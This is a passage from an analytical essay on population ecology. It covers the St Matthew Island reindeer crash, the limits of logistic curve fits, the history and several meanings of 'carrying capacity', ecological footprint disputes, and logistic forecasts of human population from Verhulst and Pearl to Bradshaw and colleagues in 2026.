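Researchers still dispute how much the food shortage contributed to the crash. Klein saw signs of a shortage well before the final winter. Between 1957 and 1963, the average weight of adult females fell by 38 per cent and of adult males by 43 per cent. He also reported that fawns had dropped from 75 to 60 for every 100 cows, and yearlings from 45 to 26. He concluded that food, interacting with the weather, had controlled the herd.

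Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, blame the weather almost entirely. They traced the figure of 75 fawns to a small sample that Klein himself had earlier rejected as biased, and calculated about 60 for both years. The reindeer had lost weight, but only to the level of mainland herds. A herd at the limit of its food is also unlikely to grow by 28 per cent a year. They argue that a food shortage would have reduced births and survival over several years, as on St Paul Island, where an introduced herd took 12 years to collapse after 1938. Severe winters can devastate even sparse populations. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, 83 per cent of the caribou died in the winter of 1996–97, although there had been only about 3 per 100 square kilometres.

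Their correction of the fawn figures is convincing, and it removes one of the main signs that the herd had begun to slow down. Their claim that the crash would have happened regardless of the state of the food is weaker. The winter of 1963–64 also brought record snow to St Paul and Nunivak, the nearest islands with weather stations, but Klein noted that reindeer on St Paul survived it well and that Nunivak, despite considerable losses, had no large die-off. He later returned to the question with two climatologists. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports their conclusion that deep, crusted snow had kept the animals from food that was already depleted. This explanation fits the evidence best. The storms explain why nearly all the reindeer died in one winter, but a herd of 6,000 could not have lasted long on an island that had lost its lichen. Miller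 and his colleagues also expected a later decline from lack of food.

Predators can overshoot in the same way. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes two pairs of wolves released in 1960 on an island with many deer. Four years later there were 13 wolves and far fewer deer, and by 1968 only one wolf was left. But such crashes are not inevitable. The reindeer introduced to South Georgia, where winters are milder, had apparently stabilised at about 4,000 when Klein wrote his 1968 paper.

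### What a good fit proves

The logistic curve fails when populations overshoot, and even its good fits are weaker evidence for it than they look. In 1940 the mathematician William Feller fitted several S-shaped functions, picked more or less at random, to S-shaped data from an experiment. Winley recounts that the logistic fitted worse than any of the others. Feller concluded that the case for the equation rested on the plausibility of its derivation, and that close agreement with data added nothing significant. There are many alternatives to the logistic. Savageau found that one general growth equation could represent nearly all the well-known cumulative probability distributions, which rise from 0 to 1 and include many S-curves.

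Even a perfect fit to the logistic curve would not show how much crowding had lowered births and how much it had raised deaths. Feller showed in 1939 that this remains true when births and deaths happen at random. *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology* (Baake and Wakolbinger, 2015) also explains his finding that the average of such random populations always stays below the logistic curve. Suppose the carrying capacity, K, is 100 and two populations have 40 and 60 animals. Each grows at 24r animals a year, while the equation gives 25r for their average size of 50. The equation therefore does not quite describe an average over many cultures, such as Gause's, even when every culture meets its assumptions about births and deaths.

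Gause accepted that a fitted curve does not explain what controls growth, and wrote that the controlling factors had to be studied directly. He studied them in yeast, whose budding slows as alcohol builds up in the medium. He measured this resistance to growth physiologically and reported that it agreed completely with the value he had calculated from the logistic curve. This is much better evidence than the fit alone, because the two estimates came from different observations. Pearl and Sylvia Parker had made a similar test with flies in 1922. They found that females in crowded bottles produced fewer offspring, so density dependence was real. But as density rose, reproduction fell steeply at first and then more gently, instead of in the straight line that the logistic equation requires.

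Uchmański would go further and give up equations for density altogether. He would instead simulate individual insects that compete for food, grow to different sizes and lay eggs, and then count them. Some of these simulated populations level off much as a logistic one does. Others oscillate or die out, depending on how the food supply behaves and how much the individuals differ. But such a model needs detailed data, which ecologists usually have only for particular cases.

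### Density dependence in long records

For most wild species, researchers have yearly counts but no experiments. In 2006, Barry Brook and Corey Bradshaw compared models with and without density dependence for 1,198 species. Median support for density dependence was between 75 and 92 per cent, depending on the method, and increased with the number of generations recorded. Traditional significance tests detected it in only a third to a half of the species. In 2005, Richard Sibly and colleagues examined 1,780 time series for mammals, birds, fish and insects and found that the growth rate per head usually falls steeply as a small population grows, then more slowly at high numbers, as in a theta-logistic with θ below 1. Other ecologists disputed their method, but Pearl and Parker's flies had shown a similar pattern.

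Counting errors can make density dependence look stronger than it is. If observers overcount the animals one year, the next count will probably be lower, and the population will seem to have shrunk because it was crowded. In 2012, Jonas Knape and Perry de Valpine reanalysed 627 population series from a large public database. Most of the series showed strong density dependence when they ignored counting errors. After they allowed for the errors, at least 45 per cent still showed density dependence, but in many of these the effect was weak and hard to detect.

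## What carrying capacity means for animals and for people

Carrying capacity has at least four meanings, and people who disagree about whether the Earth is overpopulated are often using different ones. For example, crowding can stop a population's growth at a size that its food supply cannot support for long. An ecologist would call that size the carrying capacity because births and deaths balance there, while a ranger looking at the trampled ground might use the term for a much smaller number.

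### One herd and four numbers

Suppose deer on an island live on lichen. The lichen weighs 20,000 tonnes, 1,000 tonnes grow back each year, and each deer eats one tonne a year. Shelter is scarce, so the death rate rises as the herd gets more crowded, and births equal deaths when the herd numbers 3,000. After a run of mild winters, the herd briefly reaches 3,400.

| Meaning of "carrying capacity" | Number of deer |
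|---|---|
| Equilibrium K, at which births equal deaths | 3,000 |
| Peak, the largest number ever reached | 3,400 |
| Sustainable number, the most that leave the lichen intact | 1,000 |
| Optimum, the best number by some standard | 600, for a herder who wants fat animals |

A herd of 3,000 eats 3,000 tonnes a year, so the lichen mat shrinks by 2,000 tonnes a year and lasts ten years. Yearly counts during that decade would show a population that had risen along an S-curve and settled at its ceiling. A logistic curve might fit the counts very well, with a K three times the number of deer that the island could feed permanently. Afterwards even 1,000 deer would be too many, because hardly any lichen would be left to regrow. The reindeer of St Matthew Island used up a similar stock of lichen, but their population did not level off first.

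The equilibrium and the sustainable number differ here because the deer can eat lichen faster than it grows. In Mallet's nest-box example, the two numbers are the same because the females do not use up the boxes, so sixty females could live there indefinitely.

The optimum depends on who is choosing, and a botanist might want no deer at all. In a 1986 speech that the Garrett Hardin Society has put online, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin used "cultural carrying capacity" to mean the number of people who could live at a standard they found acceptable. That number is lower than the number who could merely stay alive.

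Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) use several of these meanings in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*. They first define K as the largest average number that an environment can sustain indefinitely, and say that researchers can calculate it as the number at which growth stops. That calculation works for the nest boxes but not for the deer. For people, they separate the two numbers. Their maximum is the number at which births would equal deaths while people go on depleting stocks such as fossil fuels, and their sustainable number is much lower, at 2.5 billion.

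### From ships' holds to pastures

The geographer Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, traces the term to shipping. The earliest use he found is in an 1845 report to the US Senate on the duties that the Republic of Texas charged on ships. Ships had long paid according to tonnage, an estimate based on hull size. Boilers, fuel and fresh water took up much of a steamer's hull, so charging steamers by the cargo they could carry seemed fairer. A ship's carrying capacity in this sense is a fixed number, because the builder decides it.

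By the 1870s the term had spread to pack animals and the loads they carried. It then came to describe land, with the animals as the load. An 1886 article on New Zealand said rabbits had ruined the "stock-carrying capacity of the country", meaning the number of sheep and cattle the land could feed. Three years later, a note in *Science* reported that dry Australian land could carry one sheep per square mile for each inch of rain, and wetter land could carry far more.

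In the American West, a single number for carrying capacity suited officials, bankers and ranchers. Officials could write it into a lease as a set number of cattle on a set number of acres, bankers could lend against a herd of known size, and ranchers could in effect borrow against public land. Once fences and loans were in place, ranchers could not easily change the size of the herd when the grass changed. Sayre argues that these economic and political conveniences came first, and that the ecological theory often credited with inspiring the system was attached to it later. Frederic Clements, who developed that theory, had explicitly rejected fixed carrying capacities.

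But the amount of grass depends on rain. Suppose a ranch can feed 300 cattle in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. If its lease allows the average, 200, some grass goes uneaten in wet years and half the herd has no food in the first dry year. Researchers in arid areas soon complained that grazing capacity was hard to determine, and in 1961 two of them concluded that the semi-desert of the American Southwest had no lasting grazing capacity.

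The forester Aldo Leopold came across the term in the grazing office of the US Forest Service in 1914 and applied it to deer and quail. In his 1933 textbook on game management, he treated carrying capacity as a property of a piece of land. It varied from place to place, and a manager could raise it by supplying whatever food or cover was lacking. He used a separate term, "saturation point", for a density that a species would not exceed even on the best land, and he thought nobody had yet proved that one existed. Odum's 1953 textbook merged the two by applying both terms to the top of the S-curve. Odum warned readers, however, not to predict a maximum population from the curve unless they were sure the carrying capacity would stay much the same.

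### From livestock to people

William Godwin estimated how many people the Earth could hold as early as 1820, without using the term "carrying capacity". He treated China as an example of land farmed and settled as densely as possible, multiplied its population density by the Earth's habitable area, and got nine billion. He meant the figure to ridicule Malthus.

Colonial officials acted on the same sort of calculation. In Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, the government had taken farmland for white settlers, which left too many people on some of the remaining land. William Allan, an agricultural official, estimated how much land each person needed for staple crops, and used soil and vegetation maps from an earlier ecological survey to work out how much of each region was fit for farming. From these he calculated a "critical population density" for each area, above which he expected the soil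 to degrade. By his calculations 160,800 people would have to move, and between 1942 and 1945 the administration moved about 52,000. According to Sayre, they moved under duress, although Allan's report presented the moves as voluntary. The government had partly created the surplus itself, because the calculation took the settlers' farms as given.

In his popular 1948 book *Road to Survival*, the ecologist William Vogt applied the term to whole continents and concluded that all except North America and Antarctica were already overpopulated. In 1990 Paul and Anne Ehrlich called an area overpopulated if its people could not live there without rapidly using up non-renewable resources or damaging the land's ability to support them. By that standard, they wrote, virtually every nation was "already vastly overpopulated". Their standard uses the sustainable number from the deer example, and a country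 that burned a lot of coal or oil would fail the test however few people it had.

### Why the number moves for people

Deer all eat about the same amount, but people differ greatly in how much they consume and how much they can get from an acre. Suppose the world grows 3 billion tonnes of grain a year. If each person uses 200 kilograms, mostly eaten as bread, rice or porridge, the harvest is enough for 15 billion people. If each uses 800 kilograms, mostly as feed for the animals that supply meat and milk, the same land and farmers can supply only 3.75 billion.

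| Change to the example | People at 200 kg each | People at 800 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest of 3 billion tonnes | 15 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Better seed raises the harvest to 4 billion tonnes | 20 billion | 5 billion |
| A fifth of the 3 billion tonnes goes to fuel and industry | 12 billion | 3 billion |
| Farmers give up 0.5 billion tonnes grown with groundwater that rain does not replace | 12.5 billion | 3.1 billion |

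Inequality matters as well as the average diet. If 2 billion people use 800 kilograms each, they take 1.6 billion tonnes of the same harvest, and the rest is enough for 7 billion people at 200 kilograms each, for a total of 9 billion. Trade changes the answer for any single country, since a desert state that sells oil can import food for many more people than its own fields could feed. The last row of the table depends on how much damage people will accept. Including grain grown with groundwater that is running out gives a larger number that can only be temporary.

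The real harvest is divided in a similar way. Cohen (2017), in *How many people can the Earth support?*, put world production at about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals, enough to give 10 to 12 billion people adequate energy. In 2015–16 people ate only 43 per cent of it, animals got 36 per cent, and 21 per cent went to other uses, mainly industrial. Of about 7.5 billion people, roughly 750 million were hungry because, according to Cohen, they were too poor to buy the grain.

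Dividing a harvest by a ration also assumes that food limits the population. Cohen rejects this assumption because populations often grow fastest in poor countries with little food and slowest in rich countries with plenty. The 15 billion and the 3.75 billion are therefore the numbers of people a harvest could feed, not levels at which growth would stop.

### Published estimates since 1679

In 1995 Cohen collected 66 published estimates of how many people the Earth could support. The oldest was 13.4 billion, made by the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek in 1679. Cohen (2024) recounts in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* that half of the estimates lay between 4 and 16 billion, but those from the second half of the twentieth century ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion. He left one estimate off his chart because it came to between 10^16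 and 10^18 people.

Estimates of how many people the Earth can support have spread further apart over time, whereas measurements of a physical constant usually converge as methods improve. Cohen thinks some estimates were more political than scientific, with high figures meant to show that population growth was no problem and low ones to show that there were already too many people. Even honest authors would have disagreed, because they were answering different questions. Someone who asks how many people could survive on a minimum of calories will get a larger number than someone who asks how many could live like Canadians.

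In 2004 Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld reviewed 94 such limits and called the median, 7.7 billion, the best point estimate. Their bounds for current technology were 0.65 billion and 98 billion. The median mostly reflects which questions authors happened to ask, because the limits are not repeated measurements of the same thing with random errors. Its closeness to the actual population of recent years is not evidence that the world is full.

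Cohen lists 11 questions that anyone who gives a figure for the Earth's human carrying capacity must answer, at least implicitly. Several concern living standards, inequality and technology, but others are easier to overlook, such as how steady the population should be. Suppose the Earth can support 1 billion people during an ice age and 8 billion between ice ages. Its carrying capacity is 1 billion if the population must never fall, but 8 billion if a decline is acceptable when the ice returns. Carrying capacity also depends on the time horizon, since oil that is plentiful for the next five years will probably not be plentiful for the next 500.

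### When population growth raises the ceiling

Among the things that change K is the population itself. More people can clear more land, dig more canals and invent more. Cohen put this into a model, also in 1995, and cited George Bush's remark that every human being represents "hands to work, and not just another mouth to ...". Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, a university worksheet, gives its two equations:

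dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c × dP/dt

P is the population. The first equation is the logistic without the division by K, so the growth rate per head is r multiplied by the unused room, K − P. In the second, K changes by c places for each person added. Cohen named c after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who expected human ingenuity to solve the problems of population growth. The table shows how different values of c affect a population that starts at 1 million with an initial K of 2 million.

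| c | Effect of 1,000 extra people on K | Course of the population |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Falls by 500 | Levels off at 1.67 million |
| 0 | None | Levels off at 2 million |
| 0.5 | Rises by 500 | Levels off at 3 million |
| 1 | Rises by 1,000 | Grows exponentially without limit |
| 2 | Rises by 2,000 | Grows faster than exponentially |

When c is 0.5, every 1,000 newcomers fill 1,000 places and create 500, which reduces the unused room by 500. The unused room starts at 1 million, so another 2 million people will fill it. When c is 1, the newcomers create as many places as they fill, so the unused room stays at 1 million and the growth rate per head stays constant. When c is 2, K is always twice the population, so the growth rate per head doubles whenever the population does.

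Grinnell College, which offers students a spreadsheet of the model, gives doctors who cure diseases better when more of them work together as an example of c above 1, but it considers values between 0 and 1 the most realistic. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) objects that "carrying capacity" is mathematically meaningless when growth accelerates in this way. The objection seems right, because with a c of 2 the population never gets any closer to K in proportion to its size, and there is no size at which it would stop growing.

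For world history, Cohen set c equal to L/P, where L is a constant, so c falls as the population grows and each additional person adds less to K than the one before. The growth rate per head rises while the population is below L, where c is above 1, and falls once the population passes L. Cohen set L at 3.7 billion, presumably because that was the world population in about 1970, just after the actual growth rate had peaked. If so, the model does not explain when the slowdown came.

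The model does imply a ceiling. With L/P in place of c, the second equation has the solution K = K₀ + L × ln(P/P₀), and growth stops when P reaches K. Miller's worksheet starts in AD 1 with 252 million people and a K less than 1 million higher, which gives a ceiling of about 15.5 billion. If L were 3 billion instead, the ceiling would be 11.8 billion. The model's growth rate peaks at about 1 per cent a year, while the real rate reached 2.1 per cent. Cohen meant the equations as an idealised illustration, and they are more useful for explaining how growth can speed up for centuries and then slow down than for estimating the ceiling.

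Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, found the fit to historical estimates surprisingly close over centuries and millennia, but pointed to a flaw. In Cohen's historical version, K cannot fall as the population grows, so carrying capacity can never be lost once gained, although the deer on the island show that it can be. Stutz added a consumption term that reduces K and grows faster than the population, so that in a large enough population each extra person lowers K.

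In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) model a ceiling, K, that rises along its own S-curve from one level to a higher one as people invent and adopt technologies that lift the limit. The population can then grow in two pulses. They report that the English and Japanese populations, each with two pulses, appear to verify the model. This overstates the evidence, because a modeller who can choose two ceilings and the timing of the change between them has a good chance of fitting any population whose growth has sped up once. The fit also cannot be used to predict a third ceiling, since the spread of one set of technologies provides no information about the next.

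### Ecological footprints

Footprint accounting estimates how much productive land and water an existing population needs, rather than how many people a given area can support. William Rees, who devised the method with his student Mathis Wackernagel, first called the result "appropriated carrying capacity". He changed the name in the early 1990s after buying a television that had a smaller footprint than his old one, according to *Environmental and resource burdens associated with world biofuel production out to 2050*.

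The footprint is the total area people need for crops, grazing, timber, fish and buildings, plus the forest that would be needed to absorb their carbon dioxide. Biocapacity is the productive area that exists. Global Footprint Network's *About Earth Overshoot Day* divides biocapacity by the footprint and multiplies by 365 to find the day on which humanity has used up a year's supply. Its *Earth Overshoot Day 2026 falls on July 30* (2026) puts the footprint at 1.73 Earths. Dividing 365 by 1.73 gives 211, and July 30 is the 211th day of the year. The accounts have complete data only up to 2023, and the organisation estimated the rest. It also calculates that the yearly deficits since the early 1970s add up to 20.6 years of the planet's entire biological production.

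Carbon makes up 61 per cent of the ecological footprint, or about 1.06 Earths. The other five categories add up to 0.67 Earths. In *Does the Shoe Fit?*, Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013) objected that the measured overshoot therefore consists entirely of carbon emissions. They called the footprint too misleading for serious science or policy.

Rees and Wackernagel (2013), in *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, replied that the critics had not questioned the purpose of the accounts, which is to estimate demand for biocapacity. They define this demand to include the ecosystem area people need to "assimilate their carbon wastes". Leaving carbon out would therefore ignore one of the main things people require of nature.

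The critics replied in *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability* (2013) that the forest is hypothetical, and that plantations of fast-growing trees would eliminate the overshoot in the accounts. With the 2026 figures, the trees would have to absorb carbon a little more than three times as fast as the accounts assume. The result also depends on the estimate of how much carbon the ocean absorbs. Global Footprint Network raised that estimate in 2026, and this change and some smaller corrections moved Overshoot Day eight days later, although the actual overshoot had grown.

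Rees and Wackernagel are right that the carbon problem is real, since carbon dioxide is building up in the air because people emit it faster than land and sea absorb it. But the figure of 1.73 Earths depends heavily on how the accountants convert tonnes of gas into hectares of forest, and tonnes would describe the problem more directly. The 0.67 is not entirely reassuring either. A field that is losing its soil still counts as productive land as long as it yields a crop, so the accounts can fail to record damage that would eventually lower a carrying capacity.

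The number of people the Earth can support depends partly on their source of energy. Dividing the present population of about 8.3 billion by 1.73 gives 4.8 billion people at today's average consumption. If nobody burned fossil fuels, and the replacements took up no land, the same division would give about 12 billion, even if everyone ate as much as they do now.

### Is the term worth keeping?

Cohen calls human carrying capacity a "specious metaphor" from wildlife management and animal husbandry, because people, unlike herds, choose what to produce and consume. He doubts that a quantity so sensitive to assumptions and to an unknowable future has much scientific content. Sayre objects that a fixed carrying capacity is usually wrong, and that one that changes for reasons nobody can model explains nothing. If a population stops growing at 2 million and later grows to 3 million, an ecologist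 can always say that the carrying capacity has risen, so no observation could prove the theory false.

Others fear that people who give up the term will also forget about limits. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* defines carrying capacity as the largest population that can live at a given standard, accepts that ingenuity and cooperation can raise it, and warns purists against concluding that resources hardly matter to population size. Undark's *Ted Nordhaus Is Wrong*, a reply to a critic of the footprint, concedes that the Earth's carrying capacity is not fixed but argues that humanity is lowering it. Sayre does not deny that limits exist, but he thinks they are rarely static or easy to quantify.

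Suppose a town depends on groundwater, and rain replaces 10 million cubic metres of it a year. That is enough for 100,000 people who each use 100 cubic metres a year, or 200,000 who each use 50, and a desalination plant would allow more. Nobody can state the town's carrying capacity without first deciding how people should live and what they can afford to build, so any figure depends on its assumptions, as a population projection does.

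If the town pumps 15 million cubic metres a year, though, the water table will fall, whatever anyone decides about the right number of inhabitants. An engineer can measure the fall and estimate how many years of water remain. Deeper wells would postpone the shortage and make the capacity look larger without adding any water. Rees has warned of a similar illusion, in which better technology hides permanent damage to the underlying resources. Measurements of what people are using up, and how fast, are therefore a better guide to such limits than a single number for the population. They can also reveal a problem while the population is still growing, which a curve fitted to the number of inhabitants would not show.

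## Logistic forecasts of human numbers, from 1838 to 2026

Forecasters have fitted logistic curves to human populations since Verhulst's time, usually to predict the number at which growth will stop. The populations of Belgium, the United States and the world have all outgrown the ceilings these forecasters published. In 2026 a group of ecologists tried again, using growth rates instead of population totals.

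### Two ceilings for Belgium

Verhulst calculated his 1845 ceiling for Belgium from three population figures: 3.63 million in 1815, 4.25 million in 1830 and 4.80 million in 1845. A logistic curve has three constants (the starting population, r and K), so three evenly spaced figures are just enough to determine it. The curve through these three has an r of 2.6 per cent a year and levels off at 6.6 million. Nautilus gives 2.6 per cent as Belgium's growth rate at the time, but r is the rate at which a population close to zero would grow under the equation. Belgium's actual growth over the 30 years averaged 0.9 per cent a year.

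Verhulst was wary of the result, and in 1847 he tried a different equation:

dN/dt = r(1 − N/K)

Here r is a number of people per year. The yearly increase falls linearly as the population rises, whereas in the logistic equation the growth rate per head falls linearly. The population therefore approaches its limit more gradually. The revised curve also passes exactly through the same three figures, but levels off at 9.4 million. Belgium passed 6.6 million around 1900 and 9.4 million in the 1960s, and now has about 11.8 million people.

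The three figures did not favour either equation, and they left even the ceiling of the logistic curve uncertain. If the 1845 figure had been 1 per cent higher, the ceiling would have been 7.8 million instead of 6.6 million.

### Pearl and Reed's curve for the United States

Pearl and Reed had more to work with in 1920, since the United States had taken 13 censuses between 1790 and 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the curve in its final notation:

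N = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.0313x))

N is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million and r is 3.13 per cent a year. The inflection point falls in 1914, four years after the last census that Pearl and Reed used, so they predicted the whole upper half of the curve from the lower half.

| Census | Curve (millions) | Count (millions) | Error of the curve |
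|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | 0% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +4% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −2% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 226.5 | −23% |
| 1990 | 180.4 | 248.7 | −27% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |
| 2010 | 187.9 | 308.7 | −39% |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.4 | −43% |

The counts from 1950 onward include Alaska and Hawaii, which Pearl and Reed left out, but those two states had only 2.2 million people in 2020.

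The forecast was remarkably accurate for thirty years after publication, though the close match in 1950 was partly luck. Forecast growth was about 14 million in the 1930s and 12 million in the 1940s. Actual growth was about 9 million and 19 million, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

When the 1940 census came in almost 5 million below the curve, Pearl and colleagues fitted a new curve to all 16 counts, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. They declined to say which curve would do better in 1950 and hoped to return to the question then, but Pearl died five days before the article appeared. The new curve used three more censuses than the old one, but its forecast of 143.8 million for 1950 was less accurate than the old curve's 148.7 million. The population passed both ceilings in the 1960s.

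Refitting the curve to later data only moves the ceiling again. Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* fits a logistic model to the censuses from 1790 to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million. But this model starts with 7.8 million people in 1790, twice the census count. A single logistic curve evidently cannot fit both the early and the late growth.

Pearl and Reed had always made their forecast conditional on there being no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the climatic, biological, economic or social conditions under which the population had grown. This caveat is reasonable for any forecast, but it removes most of the value of one that runs to 2100, because some of those conditions are almost certain to change by then. Project Rhea's *Failure of the models* quotes Cohen's verdict that the logistic curve "works until it doesn't". The caveat also makes the theory very hard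 to refute.

### Why people outgrew the curves

Immigration is the most obvious reason the American forecast failed. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) attributes the excess growth after 1930 to the United States being an open system, unlike the world. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2015 that immigrants who had arrived since 1965, and their children and grandchildren, had added 72 million people. Without them the country would have had about 250 million inhabitants, still more than 50 million above Pearl and Reed's ceiling.

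Much of the rest came from the baby boom. American births rose from about 2.3 million in 1933 to 4.3 million in 1957. The population grew by 0.7 per cent a year in the 1930s and by 1.7 per cent a year in the 1950s, compared with 0.7 per cent on the curve for the 1950s. Couples had more children even though the country had become more crowded, whereas on a single logistic curve the percentage growth rate always falls as the population rises.

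Pearl's forecasts for the world also failed, which migration cannot explain. In the 1920s he estimated a limit of 2 billion people, which the world had passed by 1930. In 1936 he and Sophia Gould raised the estimate to about 2.6 billion, and the population reached that in the early 1950s. By then vaccines, antibiotics and mosquito control were cutting death rates in Asia, Africa and Latin America, especially among children, while birth rates there stayed high. Pearl had based his curves on populations in which many more children died.

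In their 1920 paper, Pearl and Reed calculated that 197 million Americans would need nearly twice as much food energy as the country's farms then produced. They expected imports to make up much of the difference unless farming or diets changed radically. American maize yields have since risen about sixfold. Worldwide, according to Nautilus, the grain harvest grew from 400 million tonnes in 1900 to 1.9 billion in 2000, somewhat faster than the population.

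Forecasters who applied Yule's test might have avoided fitting a single curve to the world's population. Its growth rate per head rose from about 0.5 per cent a year in the nineteenth century to about 2 per cent in the 1960s. Pearl and Reed allowed for such cases by suggesting a series of logistic steps, much like Yule's stacked curves, but a forecaster would need to know when the next step would begin and how high it would go.

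### A new ceiling from growth rates

Bradshaw and colleagues avoided some of these problems by not fitting a single S-curve to the whole record. They presented their 2026 paper as the first to estimate carrying capacity from human population figures alone, without assumptions about diets, land or technology. It appeared in *Environmental Research Letters* under a revised title, *Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity*.

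They began with the world's population in each year from 1800 to 2023 and calculated the growth rate per head from each year to the next. They plotted this rate against population instead of date and fitted straight lines. If a population is growing logistically, the points should lie on a line that slopes down to zero at K.

| Period | Change in the yearly growth rate for each extra billion people | Share of the variation the line accounts for |
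|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | Rise of about 0.4 percentage points | 49% |
| 1950–1961 | No clear relationship | – |
| 1962–2023 | Fall of about 0.24 percentage points | 95% |

The authors call the rising phase "facilitation", meaning that more people made faster growth possible through technology and better living conditions. The data for this phase are poor. Most yearly figures before 1950 are interpolations between scattered estimates, and the switch to United Nations data in 1950 creates a false fall in population, which the authors removed. When they tested the slope by adding random errors of up to 5 per cent to the figures, it more than doubled. The steepness of the trend is therefore unreliable, though its direction is fairly safe.

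The falling phase is much clearer, and other researchers have found it too. *Global population*, a 2024 paper, describes two straight-line phases that meet at about 3 billion people, around 1970. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the switch to about 1966. Nobody seriously disputes that the world's per-capita growth rate rose for a long time and has fallen since the 1960s.

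Bradshaw and colleagues estimated a ceiling by extending the second line until it reached zero. The line starts at about 2.9 per cent for a population of zero and falls by 0.24 percentage points per billion people, so it reaches zero at about 12 billion (2.9 divided by 0.24). Their range of 11.66 to 12.40 billion reflects only the scatter of the points around the line. It does not account for the possibility that the line will bend between the present 8.3 billion people and 12 billion. Pearl and Reed's forecast failed because of such a bend.

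The paper predicts that the world will reach this population between 2067 and 2076, but those dates do not follow from the fitted line. Starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, the line gives only about 10.7 billion in 2070, and a logistic population never quite reaches K. To reach 11.66 billion in 2067 and 12.40 billion in 2076, the population would have to grow by 82 million a year, which is about the average increase since 1962 and more than the present one. The dates therefore seem to assume that the yearly increase will not shrink, although it must shrink to zero for the population to level off at K.

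As a check, the paper fitted separate lines to seven regions and added up the ceilings, which gave 10.9 to 14.9 billion. Half of this spread comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where the falling phase began only in 2010 and the estimate runs from 3.2 to 5.2 billion. The agreement with the world figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the world's population is the sum of the regional populations.

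*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) fits a curve with no ceiling to the population from 1970 to 2023, and the curve comes within about 2 per cent of the actual figure for 2023. But its growth rate in that year is about 1.2 per cent, compared with a real rate of about 0.9 per cent. Bradshaw and colleagues were right to look at growth rates, which can show a slowdown that is not apparent in the totals.

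### Did crowding slow the growth?

The downward line shows that growth slowed while the population rose, but not that the larger population caused the slowdown. World population increased in every year from 1962 to 2023, by about 80 million a year on average, so a graph of the growth rate against population looks much like a graph of the growth rate against the date. Plotting the growth rate against anything else that increased steadily over those decades, such as girls' schooling or the use of contraception, could produce a similar line.

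The biologist Phillip Haubrock made a related criticism in a comment in the same journal. Demographers already had an account of slowing growth, the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*, answered that the transition is only a description, has no single cause or fixed order, and does not predict a nearly straight line over six decades. They pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility had fallen to about 1.8 children per woman by 1991 although incomes were modest, and to Saudi Arabia, where it averaged almost 5.8 between 1980 and 2000 despite great wealth.

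They are right that naming the transition does not explain it, but their regression is also only a description. Kerala gives their argument little support, because they attribute its low fertility to education, public health services and the empowerment of women, none of which requires crowding.

As Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge, life expectancy rose throughout the falling phase, and growth slowed because women had fewer children. If food or water shortages had slowed growth directly, death rates would probably have risen. Crowding can also lower births, as it did among Pearl and Parker's flies. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that in people it may do so indirectly, through institutions, the cost of raising children, the risk of conflict or the perception of crowding alone. These mechanisms are all possible, but if they are all allowed, almost any fall in births during population growth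 would count as an effect of density, whatever had caused it.

A better test would compare places with different densities at the same date. Bradshaw and colleagues cite one such study, in which Wolfgang Lutz and Ren Qiang found in 2002 that fertility was strongly related to the number of people per area of arable land. This gives some support for an effect of crowding, but the same study found only a weak relationship between density and population growth. The regional results also fit poorly with such an effect. Growth fell most steeply, relative to the range of each region's population, in Oceania, where Australia and New Zealand dominate the figures and people are spread very thinly. Because the poorest regions changed last, Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that the main driver of the change was development powered by fossil fuels, which is a different explanation from a shortage of room.

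Haubrock also objected that total population is a poor measure of density. The reply concedes that total population is no substitute for local density, but argues that many countries lack reliable local counts and that trade exposes nearly everyone to worldwide shortages. Its examples are the food shocks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the oil shocks after the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz began in February 2026. These are good reasons to study the planet as a whole, but evidence that shortages made people have fewer children is still missing.

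Another criticism concerned the paper's graphs of population against global temperature, emissions and the ecological footprint, since two series that both rise over time will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The authors accepted this but said they had offered the correlations as supporting evidence, not as proof of cause. They argued that their main result was safer because growth rates usually drift less than totals do. In this period, however, the growth rate fell by more than half while the population rose by more than half, so the criticism applies to the main result too.

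They answered the objection that a logistic model does not suit a changing human population by saying that the model only summarises the net relationship, and that growth has followed the line for over 60 years. They also warned that new technology or a changing climate could break the pattern. Pearl and Reed's curve had matched an even longer record, 120 years of censuses, when they published it.

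### Where the 2.5 billion comes from

The claim in the paper's title depends on the much lower number that Bradshaw and colleagues call sustainable. This is the population in the year of the rising phase when the growth rate per head was highest. They put that peak at 1.1 per cent, in 1929–30, and the population at 2.47 billion.

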